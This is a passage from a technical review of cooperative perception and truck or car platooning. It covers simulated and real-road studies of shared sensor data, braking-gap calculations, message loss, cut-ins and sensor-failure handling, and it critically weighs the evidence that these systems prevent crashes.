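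A simpler approach is to calculate whether a shared detection arrives early enough for a car to stop. *CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) recreated emergency-braking tests from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, and simulated a junction with 12 sensor units on lamp posts and traffic lights. It counted a collision as avoided if a camera detected the pedestrian or cyclist in three consecutive frames before it was too late to prevent the crash by braking at 7.72 m/s².

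When a wall hid a cyclist who was about to cross, the car's own camera detected the cyclist in time in about 33% of runs, compared with 100% for the two best-placed roadside cameras. For a pedestrian behind parked vehicles, the figures were 66% and 100%. When a cyclist rode ahead of the car in plain view, the car avoided every collision without shared data. The benefit of roadside cameras depended on their placement, and those that pointed the wrong way prevented no collisions.

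These figures assume that every message arrives and that communication and processing together take 25 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 km/h moves 0.4 metres. In the *CooperScene* road test, CoSDH's messages from three partners took 0.9 seconds, during which the same car would move 15 metres. Gamerdinger and colleagues also calculate the braking rather than simulate the drive, so their results would not include a car that brakes for a false detection.

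In a closed-loop simulation, the automated car's decisions change what happens next, so researchers can count collisions. In an early example from 2021, Qiu and colleagues built scenarios around blocked views and found that sharing lidar points removed all the crashes and deadlocks that the blocked views had caused.

*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) reports a less favourable result from the simulation platform V2Xverse. The test used only routes that the car could finish without a violation when it had perfect knowledge of its surroundings, so that errors in perception would account for any collision. A roadside unit was always nearby, because the program placed a new one 12 metres ahead of the car every five seconds. The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of routes out of 19:

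| What the car used | Routes with a collision, good communication | With a delay of 0.5 to 1 second | With position errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sensors only | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Shared raw data | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Shared detections | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Shared features (F-Cooper) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Shared features (V2X-ViT) | 5 | 8 | 5 |

With good communication, sharing sensor data prevented a collision on one or two routes out of 19. With late or misplaced data, three of the eight results were worse than driving without sharing. The position errors were at most 0.6 metres in each direction, well below the typical satellite error of 2 metres that Mohammadisarab and colleagues assumed. In one scene, the car stopped for a hidden pedestrian when communication worked properly, but hit the pedestrian when a position error made it misjudge where they were. Differences of one or two routes are too small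 to rank the systems.

### When a car has the data but does not use it

Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, compared more systems on the same platform, using 85 simulated routes, and found that sharing does not always reduce collisions. The CoDriving system hit pedestrians 3.99 times per kilometre with its own sensors and 4.21 times when it also received features from a roadside unit, while its collisions with vehicles fell from 11.54 to 9.11 per kilometre. When it received finished detections instead of features, both rates fell by about 29%. Li and colleagues ran each system only once, so the small rise in pedestrian collisions may be due to chance.

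They offer an explanation for why extra information can fail to help. Systems like CoDriving learn to drive by imitating an expert driver in recorded simulations. In the V2Xverse training data, the car's own sensors could detect 97.7% of the 7,158 things that made the expert brake. The expert never braked for a road user ahead that only the roadside unit could detect. A program trained on such examples has little opportunity to learn to brake in response to a message.

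CoSel therefore leaves the driving program unchanged and uses shared detections only to check its plans. The driving program proposes many trajectories and picks one. A separate program estimates the probability that each nearby object exists and predicts several paths for it. If a roadside unit reports a hidden car that has an 80% chance of existing, and half of its likely paths would lead to a collision, the chance that the chosen trajectory is safe is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. CoSel requires at least 0.7, so it rejects the trajectory and takes the closest safe alternative, usually the same path at a lower speed.

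Part of the improvement comes from this check rather than from sharing. The benchmark's driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations. The driving program alone scored 57.6 out of 100. Checking its plans against the car's own detections raised the score to 62.9, and adding the roadside detections raised it to 70.7. Sharing accounts for 7.8 of the 13.1 points gained (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 15.5).

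Collisions per kilometre can also be misleading if a car makes little progress. TCP, a system that uses only the car's own sensors, had 6.1 collisions of all kinds per kilometre, slightly fewer than CoSel's 6.4. But it got stuck or ran out of time on 41 of the 85 routes, compared with 18 for CoSel.

Li and colleagues also staged 72 short scenarios beside a fixed roadside unit, including 40 in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction. CoSel collided in 17 of the 72. When they erased every pedestrian from the car's own camera images and lidar data, CoSel collided in 19 scenarios with the roadside detections and 51 without them. CoDriving, which received the roadside data as features, went from 19 collisions to 32.

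This is good evidence that a car can brake for a pedestrian whom only another sensor detects, provided its software can use the message correctly. But the fall from 51 to 19 is not an estimate for ordinary streets, because a car that can never detect pedestrians is much worse off than one whose view is blocked for a few seconds. Even with sharing, CoSel had 11 collisions with pedestrians who stepped out while its sensors were working. Nine of these happened in scenarios where the pedestrian entered the lane about a second after becoming visible, which was too late for the car to stop fully.

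On the 85 routes, an object that only the roadside unit had reported made the planned trajectory too risky 303 times. The car's own sensors confirmed the danger within 6 seconds in 73% of these cases, typically 1.4 seconds after the roadside unit. At 30 mph, that is 19 metres of extra warning. In the other 27%, the danger may have passed before the car could detect it, or there may have been no danger.

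Li and colleagues also tested several connected cars on the benchmark from *MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). When cars received no messages from the others, 21 of 175 collided with a vehicle, compared with 8 when they did. The messages contained planned paths and an order of priority as well as detections, so the improvement is partly due to cars agreeing on who goes first.

### How far simulations are from real crashes

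CoSel had 6.4 collisions per kilometre in simulation, among the best results in its comparison. American drivers have about one police-reported crash per 850,000 kilometres. Simulated collisions include light contacts that nobody would report, but the simulated rate is still several million times higher. The simulated routes contain closely spaced hazards, which current driving programs often handle badly. A system that prevents a third of these collisions might prevent a much smaller or larger share of real ones.

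Wang and colleagues make the related objection that hand-built scenarios usually have little traffic and only a few kinds of encounter, so the results may not carry over to the variety of real hazards.

*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025) simulates real crashes from the German In-Depth Accident Study, a database of investigated collisions. In the simulation, a radio message from an approaching vehicle triggers partial braking, even if something blocks the view of that vehicle. Automatic emergency braking follows once the car's own sensors detect the danger. The paper reports a high added benefit over systems that use only on-board sensors.

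In that study, the approaching vehicle reports its own position, so the result does not depend on shared sensor data. A crash database also cannot show how often the system would brake when there was no danger, because it leaves out journeys without a crash.

### Two cars at blind junctions

*CooperDrive* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperative perception on real roads with two Toyota Sienna minivans. Each had a lidar, satellite positioning and a prototype radio. One sent its position and a list of detected objects to the other, which added them to its own list and planned its path with unchanged software. The five kinds of scenario were left and right turns at an ordinary intersection, left and right turns at a T-junction, and a crossing with poor visibility.

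| Measure, across all scenarios | Car alone | With shared detections |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.05 s | 6.62 s |
| Deceleration needed to avoid a crash | 0.312 m/s² | 0.060 m/s² |
| Distance to the conflict zone | 2.01 m | 4.12 m |
| Violations | 18% | 2% |

In one left turn without shared data, the car detected a vehicle approaching from the left only when that vehicle entered the zone where their paths crossed. With shared data, the car tracked the vehicle from the start and stopped early. Sensing through planning took 89 milliseconds on average, and the messages needed 90 kilobits a second. This shows that shared detections can reach a real car quickly enough to change how it drives.

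Violations fell from 18% to 2% of planning steps, but there were no crashes in either condition, so the drop does not mean that crashes fell by eight-ninths. A violation is a step at which the car entered a conflict zone or came too close to something. A planner works through many steps a second, so neighbouring steps are not independent. If one approach lasted 100 steps, a single bad stretch of 18 steps would give a rate of 18%. Qu and colleagues do not say how many runs they made, so nobody can calculate how much of the difference might be due to chance.

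The encounters also seem to have been mild. Even the car without shared data needed a deceleration of only 0.312 m/s² to avoid a crash, about 4% of the emergency braking that Gamerdinger and colleagues assumed. The second minivan also had a view of the hidden area in every test. On an ordinary road, there would often be no equipped vehicle in such a position.

### Pilots on public roads

The largest field evidence comes from New York, Tampa and Wyoming, whose transport agencies shared $45 million in federal funding from 2015. *Advancing Interoperable Connectivity Deployment* (Hartman, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2023) gives the official results. New York equipped about 3,000 vehicles, mostly from the city's fleet. Tampa equipped about 1,000, mostly private cars whose owners received toll discounts. Wyoming equipped about 325 trucks, snowplows and patrol vehicles along Interstate 80. All the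 vehicles had human drivers, and the systems only gave warnings.

Most of these warnings did not involve shared sensor data. For forward-collision and lane-change warnings, each vehicle broadcast its own position and motion. Roadside units sent information about traffic signals, curves, work zones and the weather. Tampa's pilot also included lidar detection, which comes closer to cooperative perception, but Hartman and colleagues write that positioning problems kept applications such as pedestrian collision warnings from being adequately evaluated. *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (2026) still describes the sharing of perception data between vehicles as an upcoming change.

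The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* lists the main effects on driving. In New York, a red-light warning reduced red-light running by 41%, and a lane-change warning reduced unsafe lane changes by 46%. In Wyoming, half of the drivers warned about a work zone or winter weather slowed down. Drivers there also slowed within 3 seconds of 85% of forward-collision warnings, although many would have braked for a slower vehicle anyway. Tampa's system correctly warned 14 drivers who were about to enter an expressway the wrong way.

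The list does not include a reduction in crashes. Hartman and colleagues also describe the safety results in terms of driver behaviour. They say the sites had too little valid data to reach statistically significant conclusions about many applications, partly because the data had been altered to protect drivers' privacy. The COVID-19 pandemic changed traffic during the trials, which made before-and-after comparisons difficult. New York had planned for 8,000 vehicles but lost most of them when the city's taxi commission withdrew.

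A 41% reduction in red-light running probably prevents some crashes. But the red-light warning needs only one equipped car and a traffic signal that broadcasts its timing, so the result provides little evidence about the benefit of messages between vehicles, and even less about the benefit of sharing sensor data.

The pilots were also too small to measure a moderate fall in crashes. If each of New York's 3,000 vehicles drove 10,000 miles a year (an illustrative figure), they would have about 57 police-reported crashes a year at the national average rate, and chance alone would typically change that number by seven or eight. A 10% reduction would be about six crashes, too few to distinguish from chance. The effect of cooperative perception would be even harder to detect, because only some of the 57 crashes would involve a road user hidden from the driver.

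## How is a following vehicle's blocked view covered in a platoon?

In a platoon, the vehicle ahead blocks a follower's view for the whole journey, often from only a few metres away. Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann note in *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance* that this makes it hard to steer around a hazard, because the follower cannot monitor the road well enough to change lanes safely. The follower's only option is then usually to brake.

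### What each member can detect

*CoOP*, by Strunz, Heinovski and Dressler, simulates platoons of cars on a freeway. Each car is 4.7 metres long and follows 5 metres behind the one in front. Its radar reaches 160 metres ahead and 80 metres behind, and its side cameras cover the neighbouring lanes.

With these sensors, the leader has a clear view ahead and the last car has a clear view behind. A car in the middle can detect vehicles in the lanes beside it, but little in its own lane beyond the cars directly in front and behind. The leader cannot make up for this alone. In a platoon of eight, the last car's rear bumper is 68 metres behind the leader's, so even with a clear view along the next lane, the leader's rear radar would reach only 12 metres past the end of the platoon.

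Ordinary platoon messages do not fill these gaps in a follower's view, because they describe only the platoon's own vehicles. A follower learns that the leader is slowing, but not that a car on the entrance ramp is about to merge.

### One map for the whole platoon

*Platoon-Local Dynamic Map* (Risma Carletti, Casetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a single database that combines the views of a platoon's members. "Local dynamic map" is ETSI's term for a vehicle's own record of the road users around it. Platoon members drive close together and detect many of the same vehicles, so if they just broadcast their object lists to each other, each would have to match the same car repeatedly.

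The shared map avoids most of this work by making one member responsible for each object. Every 100 milliseconds, the leader broadcasts the current assignments. Each member compares the objects on the map with its own detections, and treats a detection and a mapped object as the same if their outlines overlap and their centres are less than 2 metres apart. It then replies with new data on the objects it is responsible for and adds any detected objects that are not yet on the map.

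The responsible member also uses the other members' detections of its object. It weights each one by

C / A

where C is the detector's confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 and A is the age of the detection in milliseconds. A detection with a confidence of 80 that is 20 milliseconds old has a weight of 4. One with a confidence of 90 that is 90 milliseconds old has a weight of 1.

In simulated platoons of 20 vehicles, with radios in a tenth of the surrounding vehicles, a member had to process an average of 2.3 objects per message, compared with 14.2 when every member processed everything.

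An earlier version, described in *Platoon-Local Dynamic Map* (Risma Carletti, Casetti and colleagues, 2023), also relays messages. If a connected car behind the platoon is out of radio range of the front members, a member at the back can repeat the car's messages to them.

The map discards object lists from vehicles outside the platoon, because those vehicles number objects differently and are in range only briefly. It therefore combines the members' views but leaves out objects that only an outside vehicle detects. Suppose a van in front of the leader hides a stopped car. The leader can add the car to the map if it broadcasts its own position, but not if it has no radio and only a passing car reports it.

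### Merging traffic and lane changes

Risma Carletti and colleagues tested the 2025 map on a simulated highway. A human-driven car without a radio came down an entrance ramp and cut into the middle of a platoon travelling at 20 metres per second with 10-metre gaps. In platoons of ten, the smallest gap between members averaged about 7 metres with the shared map and 3.5 metres without it.

Platoons with and without the map both exchanged object lists, so the difference comes from how they organised the data. The program estimates a car's speed from its successive positions, and the estimate improves the longer it tracks the car. With the map, the platoon had tracked the merging car for longer, so the member behind that car had a good estimate of its speed and braked more gently than it did without the map.

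The map still gave larger minimum gaps in platoons of 15 and 20, but these platoons took longer to settle. More members could detect the merging car, so responsibility for it passed between them more often, and each change delayed the data.

Risma Carletti and colleagues did not test the map in platoons of fewer than ten vehicles. They expected little gain there, because in a platoon of five each vehicle's sensors would normally reach everything that matters. But objects within sensor range can still be hidden. In a truck platoon of any length, the first trailer blocks the second truck's view of the road ahead.

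Even a short platoon needs its vehicles' combined view to change lanes. In the method by Strunz and colleagues, the leader first checks the lane beside itself and then asks every follower to do the same. It orders the move only if they all reply that their part of the lane is free. A follower that detects danger during the move returns to its old lane at once, without waiting for an order.

The part of the lane behind the platoon matters most, because a faster car may be approaching there. The method requires that car to be at least

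(v − p)² / 2a + v × 1.0 + p × 0.8

metres away, where v is its speed and p is the platoon's. The first term lets its driver slow to the platoon's speed with a gentle deceleration a of 1 m/s². The second allows 1 second to react, and the third leaves a gap of 0.8 seconds at the end. For a platoon at 25 metres per second and a car at 35, the distance is 50 + 35 + 20 = 105 metres.

The rear radar reaches only 80 metres, so the program would miss a car 90 metres back and count the lane as free. The consequences in this example are mild, since a driver just out of range would have to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1. But with these sensors, even the whole platoon's combined view doesn't reach as far as the method's own rule requires.

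Waiting for every reply also takes time. In medium traffic, a platoon of four needed 43 seconds on average to reach the overtaking lane, compared with 30 seconds for a single imaginary vehicle of the same length. A platoon of eight needed 174 seconds, compared with 44, because the space in the next lane had often closed before the last reply arrived. A late reply only keeps the platoon in its lane, but a late brake message is more dangerous because the follower keeps its speed while the vehicle in front slows down.

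### The gap needed for braking

Suppose a leader and a follower both travel at speed v. The leader brakes with deceleration b₁ and stops after v²/2b₁. The follower continues at full speed for a delay t, then brakes with deceleration b₂. It travels vt + v²/2b₂ in total. To avoid a collision, the gap between them must be at least

vt + v²/2b₂ − v²/2b₁

*Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic with Robust Model Predictive Control-based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise* (2016) adds up the worst-case delays from communication, processing and the brakes.

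At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the formula gives these gaps:

| Braking | Delay of 0.1 s | Delay of 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and follower brake equally | 2.5 m | 37.5 m |
| Leader brakes at 6 m/s², follower at 5 m/s² | 12.9 m | 47.9 m |
| Leader stops dead, follower brakes at 5 m/s² | 65.0 m | 100.0 m |

A plausible delay is 0.1 seconds for an automatic response to a promptly received message and 1.5 seconds for a human driver. With equal brakes, only the delay matters, so the faster response shortens the safe gap from 37.5 metres to 2.5 metres. Part of that gain comes from automation, because a follower with radar and automatic brakes would also react faster than a human. *Emergency Braking With ACC* (2022) isolates the effect of a brake message, with formulas for how much it shortens the safe gap between vehicles that already have adaptive cruise control, which uses on-board sensors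 to keep a set distance.

Unequal brakes add 10.4 metres in both columns, and a faster message does not reduce this. A follower with stronger brakes than the leader needs much less room. If the leader brakes at 5 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s², with a delay of 0.1 seconds, the formula gives a negative gap. The true minimum gap is about 0.15 metres, because the vehicles come closest while both are still moving.

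Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety framework (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017) uses a stricter version of the formula. Its following distance, given in full in *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022), allows for a follower that is still accelerating when the leader brakes. If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay, an illustrative value, the 47.9 metres in the table increase to 66.1. The 12.9 metres increase only to 13.9, because the follower gains little speed in a delay of a tenth of a second.

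### What a brake message cannot cover

These gaps are based on the assumption that the leader slows only as hard as its brakes allow. *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* formally assumes that the vehicle in front never decelerates by more than its claimed maximum. The assumption fails if the leader hits something solid.

In the worst case, the leader stops instantly and the follower needs its whole stopping distance. Suppose the follower is 10 metres behind, travelling at 25 metres per second, and brakes at 5 m/s². If a message takes effect after 0.1 seconds, the follower has 7.5 metres left for braking and hits the leader at 23.5 metres per second. With no delay, it would hit at 22.9 metres per second. A real leader would move some distance as it crumpled or pushed the obstacle along, but reducing the radio delay would still make almost no difference.

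The leader therefore has to detect the obstacle early enough to stop. *Cooperative Automated Emergency Braking for CAVs under Time-Varying Communication Delays* (Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann, 2023) requires that platoon members not hit each other during emergency braking and that the leader stop before it reaches the hazard. Measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet.

A platoon can put the vehicles with the strongest braking at the back. In a real-vehicle experiment cited by Hasan and colleagues, the first, middle and last vehicles braked at 4.4, 5.0 and 6.5 m/s². From 25 metres per second they would stop in 71, 62.5 and 48 metres, so each follower needs only a small gap. But the leader needs 23 metres more to stop than it would if it braked as hard as the last vehicle.

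Another method has the vehicles brake in order from last to first, each waiting for the one behind it to confirm that it is braking. Hasan and colleagues simulated a platoon of seven at 100 km/h on a crowded radio channel, where the confirmation took 1.0 second on average to reach the leader. The leader travels 28 metres in that time. In their own version, the leader brakes gently at 3 m/s² while it waits, which would shorten its stopping distance by about 11 metres, assuming full braking is 8 m/s².

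A longer view ahead can thus replace some of the gap. If the leader in the table's second row braked at 5 m/s² instead of 6, each follower would need 10.4 metres less gap, but the leader would need 10.4 metres more clear road. If the leader were warned of an obstacle 150 metres ahead, it could stop at about 2.1 m/s², which any follower with working brakes could match. In Qu and colleagues' tests with two minivans, earlier detection similarly turned a single car's late, abrupt stop into an early, smooth one.

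A brake message mainly saves the time a follower would otherwise take to notice that the vehicle ahead is slowing. It only helps if it arrives, and *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) warns that sudden braking combined with lost messages can cause collisions within a platoon. To avoid an obstacle that the leader would otherwise hit, the platoon has to detect it earlier, either through the leader's own sensors or through a source outside the platoon, such as a roadside unit or a vehicle further ahead. The shared map would discard object lists from both of these outside sources.

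### Trucks as obstructions and as sensors

Much of the interest in platooning concerns trucks, which block more of the view than cars do. *TruckV2X* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated dataset built to measure this blocking. Its 64 scenes include a tractor and trailer, an automated car and a roadside unit, all with cameras and lidar.

In these scenes, the truck typically hid 10 to 30 objects within 120 metres from the car. The trailer also hid objects from its own tractor, usually up to 10 when driving straight and 20 to 30 in a turn. But the truck had sensors of its own, so it could report much of what it hid. Xie and colleagues measure this with an occlusion recovery rate:

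hidden objects that the partner detects / all hidden objects

If 20 objects are hidden from a car and the truck detects 16 of them, the rate is 0.8.

| Vehicle with the blocked view | Partner | Occlusion recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Truck | Above 0.8 in more than 60% of cases |
| Car | Roadside unit | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Truck | Roadside unit | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Truck | Car | Mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |

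The truck helps the car most when the two are close, usually within 50 metres, because the truck itself then often blocks the car's view and has sensors on its far side. The car helps the truck less because the truck's sensors are high enough to see over most traffic. The truck's blind spots are mainly behind buildings, where the car may have no better view.

A follower close behind a truck is in much the same position as the car in these scenes, which suggests that the leader is a good partner for it. The rates do not apply directly to platoons, because the scenes contain none and the vehicles mostly drove below 8 metres per second. Xie and colleagues also describe the rates as a theoretical upper bound.

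In their detection tests, the car working alone had an average precision of 10 out of 100 for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, by a lenient standard of overlap. This rose to 23 with finished detections from the truck and roadside unit, and to 30 with their raw lidar data. Finished detections lowered the truck's score for heavy vehicles from 55 to 53, while raw data raised it to 72. Xie and colleagues explain that each partner often detects only one side of a large vehicle and so misjudges its outline. Object lists need the least radio capacity, but they may therefore work poorly for one of the most dangerous things a truck platoon could meet, another truck stopped in its lane.

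### Asking the leader for its view

Continuous sharing uses radio capacity even when the road is clear. *Situation-aware Autonomous Driving Decision Making with Cooperative Perception on Demand* (Liu, 2024) tested a following car that requests the leading car's sensor data only when it needs them. The two cars are in ordinary urban traffic, not in a platoon.

The follower's program estimates what the leading car intends by comparing that car's speed with the typical speed at that place. If the typical speed is 10 metres per second, a car at 10 is probably driving normally, one at 5 hesitating and one near 0 stopping. The program updates the probability of each intention with every measurement. Twice a second, it chooses whether to request data and whether the follower should speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Each request carries a fixed penalty, but the program receives a reward if it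 makes the request when the leading car is behaving unusually or the time to collision is short.

In one demonstration, the leading car hid another vehicle from the follower on a single-lane road. When the hidden vehicle stopped suddenly and the leading car began to slow, the follower requested the leading car's data and slowed down safely. Liu ran 100 trials of a different case, in which the leading car gave way to a hidden car at a T-junction. With data shared on request, the follower began braking at a greater distance and stayed further from the leading car than it did without shared data. It did almost as well as it did with continuous sharing. The simulation had no communication delay.

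This method would add little warning in a platoon. The follower usually makes its request after the leading car has begun to slow, and a platoon leader already reports its slowing in its routine messages. A follower that decides twice a second also travels 12.5 metres between decisions at 25 metres per second, which is more than the gap in the platoons described above.

*SRA-CP* (2025), a newer method, lets a vehicle request data on the riskiest hidden areas, as the system by Zheng and colleagues does, instead of waiting for the leading car to react. For a follower in a platoon, the road ahead of the leader is always hidden and relevant, so the follower would send requests almost constantly. The leader might as well broadcast its forward view all the time, and the follower could then request data only on the lanes beside it.

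## Does platooning prevent crashes?

The claim that platoons are safer can mean either that automatic control with radio messages is safer than a human driver at the same gap, or that a platoon at short gaps is safer than the same vehicles driven further apart. The evidence for the first is much stronger, but platooning prevents crashes only if the second is also true, because the vehicles would normally keep further apart without a platoon.

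### Reaction time and spare distance

California's transport department, Caltrans, has tested truck platoons with time gaps as short as 0.6 seconds, or about 15 metres at 55 mph. Caltrans' *Truck Platoon Testing Allowed Under Assembly Bill 669* (2019) states that the second and third trucks begin to respond within 0.2 seconds when the leader brakes. Caltrans' *Truck Platoon Testing Allowed Under Assembly Bill 1671* (2023) puts an average human driver's reaction time at 1.4 to 2 seconds.

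The table applies the braking formula from the previous section to several followers at 55 mph. In the last column, the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower at 5 m/s².

| Follower | Time gap | Delay | Distance left, equal brakes | Distance left, weaker brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message-assisted control | 0.6 s | 0.2 s | 9.8 m | Collision |
| Human driver | 0.6 s | 1.5 s | Collision | Collision |
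| Adaptive cruise control, no messages | 1.6 s | 0.8 s | 19.7 m | 9.6 m |
| Attentive human driver | 3 s | 1.5 s | 36.9 m | 26.8 m |
| Distracted human driver | 3 s | 3.5 s | Collision | Collision |
| Message-assisted control | 1.8 s | 0.2 s | 39.3 m | 29.3 m |

The 1.6-second gap is a typical minimum for adaptive cruise control on heavy trucks, and Caltrans uses the 0.8-second delay in an example. The 3-second gap and the distracted driver's delay are illustrative.

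At a gap of 0.6 seconds, message-assisted control avoids a collision that a human driver could not, which supports the first claim. The second claim is harder to judge. An attentive driver 3 seconds behind has almost four times as much distance to spare as the platoon truck, but a distracted driver has none. The answer depends on whether a platoon would prevent more crashes from inattention than a longer gap would prevent from weak brakes, faults or cut-ins.

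Message-assisted control with a 1.8-second gap leaves the most distance. Platoons that use the short gap lose most of that distance to save fuel, and Caltrans puts the saving at 10 to 15%.

### A brake message compared with camera images

Sharma, Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *CADET*, simulated two ways for a follower to detect that its leader has braked suddenly. In the first, the leader sent a brake message, which usually arrived in 20 milliseconds and always within 50. In the second, the follower sent its camera images to a data centre, where a neural network detected the leader. The connection typically added 30 milliseconds, or 100 in the slowest cases, and detection took another 30 to 50.

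At 20 mph, the camera-guided follower kept a safe distance, which Sharma and colleagues set at 10 metres. At 40 and 60 mph, it came closer than 10 metres before it started to brake. The follower that received messages stayed more than 12 metres away at those speeds. It also avoided a collision at every network delay tested, while the camera-guided follower failed at the 90th and 99th percentiles of delay.

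The camera-guided follower was at a disadvantage because a real car would normally process its images on board. In the slowest cases, the camera route took about 150 milliseconds and the message 50. At 60 mph, a car travels 2.7 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds, and an on-board computer would eliminate most of that delay. The test also didn't include a human driver or a vehicle following at a longer gap. It shows that a direct message is better than a slow camera link at a short gap, which is only a small part of the first claim.

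### Lost messages and string stability

Engineers usually design a platoon to be string stable, which means that a disturbance such as sudden braking does not grow as it passes down the line. If the leader brakes at 2 m/s² and each follower has to brake 10% harder than the vehicle ahead, the tenth vehicle has to brake at 2 × 1.1⁹, or 4.7 m/s². If each follower brakes 10% less hard than the vehicle ahead, the tenth needs only 0.8 m/s².

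Messages help because they prevent delays from adding up. In Caltrans' example, five vehicles use adaptive cruise control without messages and each responds 0.8 seconds after the one ahead, so the fifth responds 3.2 seconds after the leader.

A string-stable platoon can still crash, because string stability limits how much a disturbance grows from one vehicle to the next but does not set a minimum gap. If the leader brakes hard enough, the first follower can run out of room. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* tests this with ten simulated cars travelling at 30 metres per second, 18.3 metres apart. The leader brakes suddenly for a crash ahead, and heavy traffic in the next lane rules out steering around it. Each car sends its intended acceleration to the car behind ten times a second, and each follower also tracks its gap to the car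 ahead.

When only one message in eight arrived, some of the string-stable control settings led to collisions. The researchers varied the time gap for three of those settings, and the platoon needed at least 0.675 to 0.75 seconds to avoid a collision. The main test used 0.6 seconds, so an extra 4.5 metres or less would have prevented the collisions in those three settings.

The researchers also made messages fail at random. When 80% failed, one setting usually kept every gap above 8 metres, but a few of the thousands of runs ended in a collision. With another setting, the smallest gap shrank sharply once more than 70% of messages failed, and at 82% about a quarter of runs ended in a collision. Vehicles that responded more slowly to a braking command did worse, which matters for heavy trucks.

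A loss rate of 80% is extreme for cars so close together, given that Mohammadisarab and colleagues' simulated radios lost 65% of messages at 500 metres. The researchers included such high rates as a worst case, which an attacker could cause deliberately. Their results suggest that a platoon can tolerate many scattered losses but should open its gaps as soon as the radio link becomes unreliable, before anyone has to brake.

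In another test, the crash site was 380 metres ahead, again with 80% of messages lost. The lead car hit it at any speed above 30.5 metres per second, but the cars in the platoon typically hit each other only above 31.5. So at 31 metres per second, the lead car would hit the crash site, but the platoon's cars would usually not hit each other.

### Cut-ins, junctions and pile-ups

A car can fit into a 15-metre gap, and in a 2017 demonstration of the California trucks, other drivers did not hesitate to change lanes into the gaps. Caltrans treats this as an advantage because the platoon did not obstruct traffic. But a 4.7-metre car in the middle of the gap would have only about 5 metres in front of it and 5 behind, and a vehicle travelling at 55 mph covers 5 metres in about 0.2 seconds.

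If a car cut into the platoon, the truck behind it would still receive the leader's messages, but the car would send none, so the truck would have to detect the car's braking with its own sensors. Caltrans' system responds by gradually opening a longer gap. Until the gap opens, the truck is much too close to a car that could brake without warning and can probably stop in a shorter distance than the truck. A shorter gap between trucks would discourage drivers from cutting in, but would leave even less room if one did.

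Long platoons make this problem worse at junctions. If each truck is 22 metres long (an illustrative figure) and the gaps are 0.6 seconds, a platoon of three is about 96 metres long and passes the end of an entrance ramp in 4 seconds at 55 mph. A platoon of ten is about 350 metres long and takes 14 seconds. A driver who reaches the end of the ramp beside the longer platoon may have to stop or cut in. Opening the gaps before each junction would give drivers room to merge, but the trucks would save less fuel. *Impact on Traffic Flow* (2022), from ENSEMBLE, a European project on platoons of mixed truck brands, concentrates on places like these, where the highway layout changes.

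Caltrans's strongest safety claim is that coordinated braking could completely prevent multi-vehicle pile-ups if all the vehicles were connected and automated. Its research team developed a system that brakes all the trucks in a platoon together if one driver brakes or one truck's sensors detect a hazard. The system adjusts each truck's braking so that the gaps stay nearly constant. The team tested it on an airfield test track with tractors alone, with empty trailers and with fully loaded ones.

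Most other vehicles on today's roads would not receive the platoon's messages, so a driver behind the last truck would still have to react to its brake lights. Keeping the gaps constant also means that no truck can brake harder than the one with the weakest braking, which lengthens the leader's stopping distance.

### Sensor errors and failures

Small measurement errors seem to matter little. Papadoulis, Imprialou and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating and Modelling the Safety Impact of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated motorway traffic with four levels of sensor error and counted conflicts:

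| Share of connected and automated vehicles | Baseline | Largest sensor error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 730 | 730 |
| 25% | 641 | 645 |
| 50% | 358 | 336 |
| 75% | 130 | 141 |
| 100% | 60 | 56 |

The differences between the last two columns are small and go in both directions, so they are probably due to chance. The large fall down each column combines the effects of automation, connection and platooning, so it does not show what platooning adds.

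A sensor that stops working altogether is more serious, and a platoon has a way to deal with it that a lone truck does not. Koo, Park and colleagues, in *Phalanx* (2023), use the other trucks' sensors as a backup. If a truck's speed sensor fails, its computer can estimate the speed from that of the truck ahead and the change in the gap:

own speed = speed of truck ahead − change in gap / time between measurements

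If the truck ahead transmits a speed of 25 metres per second and the gap shrinks by 0.1 metres in 0.1 seconds, the follower is travelling at 26 metres per second. If the follower's forward camera fails, it can no longer detect the lane markings, so it uses its lidar to follow the trailer ahead. A trailer swings towards the inside of a bend, so the truck ahead also sends images from its rear camera, which show where the trailer is in the lane. If the follower's camera and lidar both fail, it relies on those images alone.

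Koo and colleagues tested six combinations of failures on three trucks built at one-fourteenth scale, and the trucks stayed under control in all six. The average error in the estimated gap was at most 3.9 centimetres, equivalent to about 54 centimetres at full size. The trucks travelled at about 1 metre per second or less. The method assumes that a failed sensor stops sending data immediately, and a sensor that keeps sending wrong data would be harder to handle. The method was meant only to keep the platoon under control until it could reach a safe place.

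### The US government's hazard analysis

*Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems* (Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone, 2021), a study for NHTSA, examines two hypothetical designs. In the first, one truck follows another and controls its speed automatically while its driver steers. In the second, two trucks follow a leader and control both their speed and steering automatically. Both designs have an attentive driver in every truck.

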